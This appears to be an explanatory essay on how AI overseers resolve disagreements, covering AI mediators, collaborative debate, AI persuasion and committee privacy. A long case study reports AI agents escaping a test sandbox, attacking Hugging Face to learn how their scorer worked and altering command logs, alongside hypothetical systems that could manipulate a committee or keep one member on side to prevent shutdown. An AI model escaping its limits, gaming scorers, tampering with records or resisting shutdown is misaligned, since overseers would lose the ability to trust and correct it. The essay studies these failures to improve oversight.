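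Critics also object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that maximising consensus may conflict with deliberation, since even Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of what to maximise, the training data and the voting formula all contain a view of what deliberation is for. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet lose the chance to build those relationships. That loss may matter a great deal to a committee whose members must work together for years.

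*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, suggests that a group statement can record both what the group agrees on and where it still differs, and so serve as an agenda for a vote or negotiation. The release committee's statement might record that all four members would withdraw the model if testers broke its safeguards, but that they disagree about whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. That would be more useful than a vaguer statement that everyone likes.

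Later work has mostly extended the idea instead of repeating the test on expert committees. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. That could help a consultation of thousands, but an overseer who delegates her part has less reason to examine the evidence herself. People may also distrust the method. In a 2025 survey experiment in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run one to be worse.

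### Advisers who may change their minds

Questions with known answers allow a test of accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* starts with two AI models, called consultants, that have given different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. A weaker model acts as the judge. In ordinary AI debate, each consultant must defend its first answer to the end. The collaborative version adapts double crux, the technique in which people look for the sub-question that divides them:

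1. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every specific conflict between them.
2. For each conflict, it states which side has the stronger argument, or that neither does.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The exchange stops when the consultants agree, or after five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject one on which they agree.

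One puzzle in the study asked for a step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, from 3 + 3. The crux is whether any complete calculation using that 6 reaches 24. A weak judge can check this more easily than it can solve the puzzle. In the debate version, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds as the simpler and more intuitive step without producing such a calculation. Both procedures led to the right answer here, but debate required one side to keep arguing for an answer it couldn't support.

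The researchers used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only those on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. They compared the two procedures with "independent advice", in which each consultant argued for its answer without seeing the other's argument. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the question sets and two small judge models.

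| Consultants | Better consultant alone | Judge alone | Independent advice | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% on average. Always following the better consultant would have given 64.6%, more than any procedure achieved on average. The results also depended heavily on which models were paired. Collaboration did worse than independent advice with GPT-4o and Claude, but better than even the stronger consultant with GLM and Kimi.

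A further experiment tested the case where an overseer doesn't know which consultant is better. The researchers rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, so following either one would score about 50%. Collaboration then averaged 54% for the first pair and 64% for the second, while debate averaged 42% for both. The collaboration results are better evidence that the exchange itself can help. On the hardest question set, though, collaboration between GPT-4o and Claude scored only about 35%.

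### Agreement on the wrong answer

The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases with either pair. In the 607 cases where they agreed under one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, that judge adopted their answer 605 times. The judge's accuracy is therefore roughly

P(agree on the right answer) + *q* × P(still disagree),

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks correctly between two remaining answers. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 36%, and still disagree in 4%. A judge who tosses a coin in that last 4% is right 62% of the time overall. A judge who picks correctly nine times out of ten there is right 63.6% of the time. A much better judge barely improves the result, because the consultants have already settled most of the cases.

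The main failure is an "agreement trap", in which the consultant that began with the right answer gives it up. The figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that this happened in at least a third of the disputes. The study also counts each kind of move, which shows how often the models switched answers.

| Model | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% of turns | 87% of turns |
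| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether or not it was right, so its agreement with Claude was very little evidence that the answer was correct. Kimi switched much more often when it was wrong than when it was right, which helps explain why its pair did better.

Brier scores suggest that the two open models' stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so it would not have helped the judge spot errors. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75%, which means a model that always reports high confidence scores about 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. GLM scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* nevertheless links better calibration to reaching the right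 consensus.

The study assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and it states that a dishonest model would undermine both debate and collaboration. The danger may be greater in collaboration, because a persuasive liar can win over the honest consultant, and the judge then sees no objection. In a debate, the honest consultant must keep objecting. An overseer could reduce this risk by reading the consultants' original answers and their reasons for each switch, and by asking a separate evaluator to examine a sample of the agreed answers.

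All four consultants date from 2024 or 2025 and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but they might defend a wrong answer more convincingly. The procedure also gave no clear benefit to stronger judges. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate on average for the weakest judges, but about three points lower for the others.

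### Debates with human judges

The judges in that study were all AI models, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with collaboration than with debate. Experiments on debate with human judges have had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of written arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a story they had little time to read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% when they consulted a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

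In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue over questions about a story that the human judges could not see. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had some solid evidence even if they distrusted both sides. Overseers could copy this by letting AI advisers quote test records and having software check each quotation, although a genuine quotation can still mislead.

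The advantage is less certain when the judge has the same documents as the debaters but lacks the expertise to interpret them, as is common in oversight. In the October 2026 study of debates on unfamiliar science, reading a debate made people more accurate, but many were still wrong. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after consulting one AI adviser. These studies are a reason to show an overseer opposing arguments, but not to expect her to reliably identify the right one.

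### When the adviser is too persuasive

An AI system that can help a judge understand an argument may also be able to persuade her when the system is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

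Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the policies, researched them for about eight hours each, and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. The gap narrowed but remained after two four-hour coaching sessions in which debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

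Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A committee could set similar limits on an AI adviser and give members time to check each claim. Even with those limits, the adviser might be as persuasive as a champion debater.

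The experiment measured changes in the public's opinions on UK policies, so it is weaker evidence about specialists assessing a technical risk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was smaller but still substantial among people who knew more about the issue. In an earlier study (2025), Hackenburg and others found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

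A mediator can influence a group without arguing for anything. Suppose all five members of a committee would accept either a 60-day trial or a full release with extra monitoring. If the developer's own AI drafts only statements that favour release, the members may sincerely endorse one without ever comparing it with a trial. They can vote against a statement they dislike, but voting doesn't protect them if the AI leaves out one they would have preferred. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models tend to flatter their users.

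Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements from Google's Habermas Machine explained how opinions shifted in their citizens' assembly. But the assembly discussed matters such as prisons and Brexit, not whether to release a Google product, so the finding would not reassure a regulator who wanted to use the system to mediate a dispute about Google. The regulator could ask a body unconnected to Google to run the system, let participants add their own drafts to the ballot, and compare the results with those from a rival supplier's system.

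### Can the committee talk in private?

An overseer may also worry about who can read what she tells a mediator. Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* proposes research, as Direction 21, on how a committee can discuss an AI system without the system observing. Suppose the security lead suspects that a deployed system is pursuing the wrong aims. If she proposes shutting it down and loses the vote, and the system learns of her proposal, it might make a later shutdown harder. She may therefore say nothing until she is sure of winning, which could be too late.

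The first safeguard is ordinary physical and computer security. Critch and Krueger also suggest inspecting a system for signs that it has worked out private information, then restoring an earlier version that hasn't. Another option is to design the system to act the same way whether or not it has seen the committee's discussions, using methods that researchers developed to stop algorithms from discriminating by sex or race. But if the system never acts on leaked information, the committee may not notice the leak, and the system would still have the information if the safeguard later failed.

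Direction 22, by contrast, is research on AI systems that model how their committee deliberates, so that they can fill gaps in its instructions by predicting what the members would have decided in a longer meeting. A designer might treat the members as negotiators with different goals, fit that model to their past behaviour and use it to forecast their decisions. This could save time and help the system be as cautious as the committee would want. It could also help the system manipulate the committee, for example by showing which member to persuade. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the two directions are nearly opposite and leave open how to pursue both.

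The Habermas Machine already contains a simple model of each participant, which it uses to predict how they will rank every draft. Such a model is much less worrying if the mediator is separate from the system under discussion. A committee could run the mediator on its own computers, delete members' private comments after each decision, and discuss any shutdown without AI in the room. Even then, the supervised system could make predictions from the committee's published decisions. If those show that the committee has never shut anything down without a unanimous vote, the system can infer that keeping one member on its side is enough to prevent a shutdown.

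## What do these mechanisms assume about the institutions that use them?

An AI mediator can help a committee only if the mediator's operator is impartial and someone acts on the committee's decisions. The older procedures for settling disagreement also depend on the institutions that use them.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The overseers share at least one aim | No plan suits all of them better than having no agreement |
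| They can see the same evidence | They argue about facts that one of them could have settled |
| Their errors are partly independent | Extra overseers add confidence but little accuracy |
| They report honestly and can dissent safely | The procedure combines only what members think it is safe to say |
| The convener is neutral | The convener can steer the outcome by choosing the questions or participants |
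| Someone has authority to carry out the result | Whoever dislikes the result can ignore it |
| There is time before the technology moves on | The decision concerns a system that a newer one has replaced |
| The right parties are in the room | Members can agree to put the costs on people who are absent |

The best-documented test of these assumptions in AI is an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI found that they got around its controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

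The company invited researchers from two outside AI safety organisations to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

### Who could see the evidence

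Even people in the same company may have different evidence. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. As in the hidden-profile experiments, some people knew a fact that others needed. Sharing it might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given the leaders a reason to delay the tests.

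The outside researchers saw far more than the public did. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added 1,196 from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which made it less likely that the company's selection had skewed the findings. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in their final set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

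The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. If Wijk and colleagues are right, locking up the answers would do little to stop agents that already had them.

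The reports also seem to differ on tampering. OpenAI said it saw attempts to manipulate the record of agents' commands, but none had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside researchers found small, successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two teams may have been describing different records.

In other cases, outsiders see the evidence but cannot publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.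 But he argued that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap and so make the risks worse.

His argument is reasonable, but it supports withholding the evidence from rivals, not from a regulator bound to secrecy. METR had at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

A private document can also leave a different impression from the public one. According to Brinsa's second-hand account, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An overseer who read only the public version could easily have thought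 Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed.

### Whether the errors were independent

The two reports on the attack are not fully independent checks. Both relied on records that OpenAI held, and OpenAI (2026) said in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. If an agent had deleted a record without leaving a trace, both teams would have missed the deletion.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the outside researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

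In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reviewer to check, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. This gave the researchers more reason to accept the first reviewer's mistake. They saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

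A model from another developer might have been a more independent check, but OpenAI would have had to give a rival's model access to its confidential records, and that model might have had some of the same tendencies. The researchers did not have time to read everything themselves, so they would have understood much less without AI.

### Honest reports and neutral conveners

OpenAI decided whether to invite investigators and which dates they could examine, and it agreed with them on the seven questions. The agreement excluded related incidents during training in May, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards and its response. The absence of criticism on these points is therefore not evidence of approval.

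METR did not charge OpenAI for the investigation, but the researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies provide access and computing. Free computing is a weaker temptation than a fee if an evaluator can use it only for the investigation.

Some NRC staff worried that objecting would harm their careers, while evaluators may worry more about losing future access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They acknowledged that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their main conclusions. This disclosure helps readers, but they still cannot see what the researchers would have written without that concern.

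OpenAI had more control over an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had tested in the same way. So a company with approval rights does not always remove unflattering findings, but readers would not know if it had removed others.

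Evaluators have also objected in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. Later that year, Anthropic still gave METR extensive access for an 11-week assessment. This is encouraging, but one well-known evaluator's experience with one company is weak evidence of how a less prominent critic would be treated.

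Anthropic has also promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this commitment. An embedded evaluator could see problems as they develop, but she would rely on the company's goodwill every day. Her independence would depend largely on whether the company could dismiss her and whether she could publish an objection without its permission. If developers paid into a common fund and a separate body assigned the evaluators, an evaluator who wrote a critical report would be less likely to lose future work over it.

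Honesty does not guarantee accuracy either. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's scores on AI benchmarks were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but METR had warned in May that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

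### Shared aims

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and US President Donald Trump disagreed. Companies that support a slowdown in principle still have to agree on how much to slow down and who goes first.

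The kind of agreement that rival companies need depends on what each would do if it knew the others were slowing down. If it would slow down too, reliable inspections might be enough, because its only reason not to slow down is the risk of being left behind. If it would try to pull ahead, the agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. Discussion could reveal which situation the companies are in, but a company planning to pull ahead would have a strong reason to hide its plan.

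METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up does not prove that Amodei's call was insincere, because most of the period measured, from October 2025 onward, came before the call.

Governments that want to stay ahead of each other may still share a narrower aim, such as not mistaking an accident for an attack. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the US also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel is useful if both governments have that aim, but it would do much less to settle how fast either should develop AI.

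### Authority to act

In September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If an auditor objected to a model's release, the company could therefore still release it, though customers and investors might pressure the company. By contrast, European data protection authorities can bind one another by a vote.

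Companies in the US also have wide discretion over what to reveal. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail about the July attack. Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted in Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

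Such a body would make access less dependent on the company. It could publish findings that a regulator or court could use. It might not have the power to order changes, since the transportation board makes recommendations and leaves the rules to other agencies.

A company may also be the judge of its own commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not compel Anthropic to act as if the models had crossed the threshold.

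OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI companies should have to monitor and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. This duty would give overseers better evidence, but they would still need authority to act on it.

### Time

METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. The review could still influence later decisions, but an overseer worried about the newest model needed more recent evidence.

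A formal dissent at the NRC should take about ten and a half months, and AI could change greatly before a similar process finished. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Evaluators may also need longer to examine each new model, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

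Specialists can also be slow to anticipate such changes. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic, though with a wide margin of error.

A hurried investigation can miss important facts. The outside researchers had planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face attack. On their third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, usually meant an agent that had organised much of the work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Publishing in stages would provide both the early facts and a full account, if the investigators could correct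 their early findings.

The length of a disclosure delay depends on the date it is measured from. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

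OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the link, but its staff had known about an earlier message board since at least 27 June, and another internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission around 26 May. A law requiring disclosure within days of discovering harm to another company would not have covered either event. Requiring a confidential report whenever an agent escaped its limits could have alerted a regulator eight weeks earlier, but it would also have produced many reports about minor failures.

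### Who takes part

OpenAI and the outside researchers together chose the investigation's questions. Other affected people might have chosen different ones. OpenAI reported that the attack did not affect its own customers' data, but the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and retrieved parts of private datasets, so a Hugging Face user would want to know whether the agents had seen her files.

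Hugging Face had the staff and records to publish its own account in July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found this account more technical than OpenAI's, which included no code and omitted the exact prompt given to the agents. Individual users could not have run such an inquiry. An investigation could include them by appointing a representative for them to propose questions before the parties set its scope.

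### Capture

Critics argue that procedures built on agreement favour parties that are already organised and well funded. The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 10 million people $100 each. The rule would save $1 billion and cost $500 million, so it is worth having. But each company has a reason to spend millions opposing it, while no member of the public would spend more than $100 supporting it, and most would hope that someone else would pay.

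AI developers have further advantages because they hold the evidence, employ many of the specialists and can decide which evaluators to admit. If a procedure requires consensus, a company that benefits from the existing rules can keep negotiating without ever agreeing. If the parties do settle on a weak rule, the public may believe it is fair because they agreed to it.

Defenders can reply that the same companies would have these advantages in private lobbying, which leaves less of a public record. An open procedure can also pay poorer groups' expenses, publish companies' claims, and change what happens if the talks fail. A developer has little reason to compromise if it can release its model while negotiations continue. Making it wait for an agreement would give it a strong reason, but this works only if someone outside the talks can set and enforce that condition.

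### Political choices presented as expertise

Another objection is that expert procedures can conceal a political choice. The danger is about the same whether AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.97 or 2, so someone has to decide how much acceleration should trigger a response. Someone also has to decide which risks count as "low". Even if two experts agree that a risk is low, the people exposed to it might not accept it when the benefits go mainly to a company's shareholders.

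If a panel announces one overall verdict, the public may not notice that anyone made a choice. Politicians can also defend an unpopular decision by saying the experts left them no alternative. More accurate estimates would not solve this problem, because critics are asking who had the right to decide.

A panel can answer part of the objection by publishing its estimate of the risk and leaving an accountable body to set the acceptable level. That body would then have to defend the limit in its own name. The separation is never complete, because choosing what to investigate is also a political decision. When OpenAI and the researchers left its safeguards out of the Hugging Face investigation, they affected which failures the public could discuss. But without expert advice, someone would still have to choose a limit, and they would know less about the danger.

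### Delay

Careful procedures also take time, and delay usually helps whichever side prefers the existing situation. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, a quick decision is right 70% of the time, and a ten-month review is right 90% of the time. The review cuts the average harm from 30 units to 10, so it is worthwhile only if waiting does less than two units of harm a month. If people are using a dangerous system in the meantime, waiting could easily do more harm than that.

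Overseers can limit this drawback by taking temporary measures before they agree on the cause. On 25 July, a month before either report appeared, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It did not need to know whether the agents had been looking for answers or for information about the scorer.

OpenAI chose to do this itself, after the harm had occurred. To get the same protection elsewhere, a regulator would need a rule fixed in advance, such as an automatic pause when an agent escapes its test environment. A pause also has drawbacks, particularly if it interrupts useful work, so the rule should specify when the pause ends and what evidence could extend it.

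### Keeping overseers separate

Some of these problems are reasons not to seek agreement among overseers at all. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping public agencies can make government more reliable, because one may catch what another misses. Three separate bodies are also harder for a company to capture than one committee.

Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of real dangers, and any of them can stop a system. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they form a single committee, which pools its evidence and misses 5%. Separation is safer in this example, but its advantage disappears if they share the same errors too often. If all three rely on one report in a share *s* of cases, and that report also misses 20% of dangers, their combined rate of missed dangers is

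0.2*s* + 0.008(1 − *s*).

This exceeds 5% once *s* is above about 22%. Separate overseers who mostly read the developer's own tests could therefore do worse than a committee that examines the evidence thoroughly. They would also cause more needless stops, because any one of them can act alone.

Separate overseers can also become careless because each expects another to find the problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites could reduce security for this reason, or because having more guards raises the chance that one of them is a thief. Developers may also receive conflicting orders from separate overseers, and may be able to seek approval from the most lenient one.

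The reports on the Hugging Face attack show one advantage of separate judgements. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and readers could see that the two teams disagreed about the agents' motive. If the teams had needed to agree on a single text, they might have found the right explanation together, or settled on a vague sentence about cheating.

Overseers can receive the same alerts and records but write their judgements separately, and negotiate only when they need a single action. Sharing evidence makes them more likely to make the same mistakes, so at least one of them should also run her own tests. Under this arrangement, an outside evaluator would have received the alert of 27 June and could have disagreed with the on-call staff's advice that the run did not need to stop.
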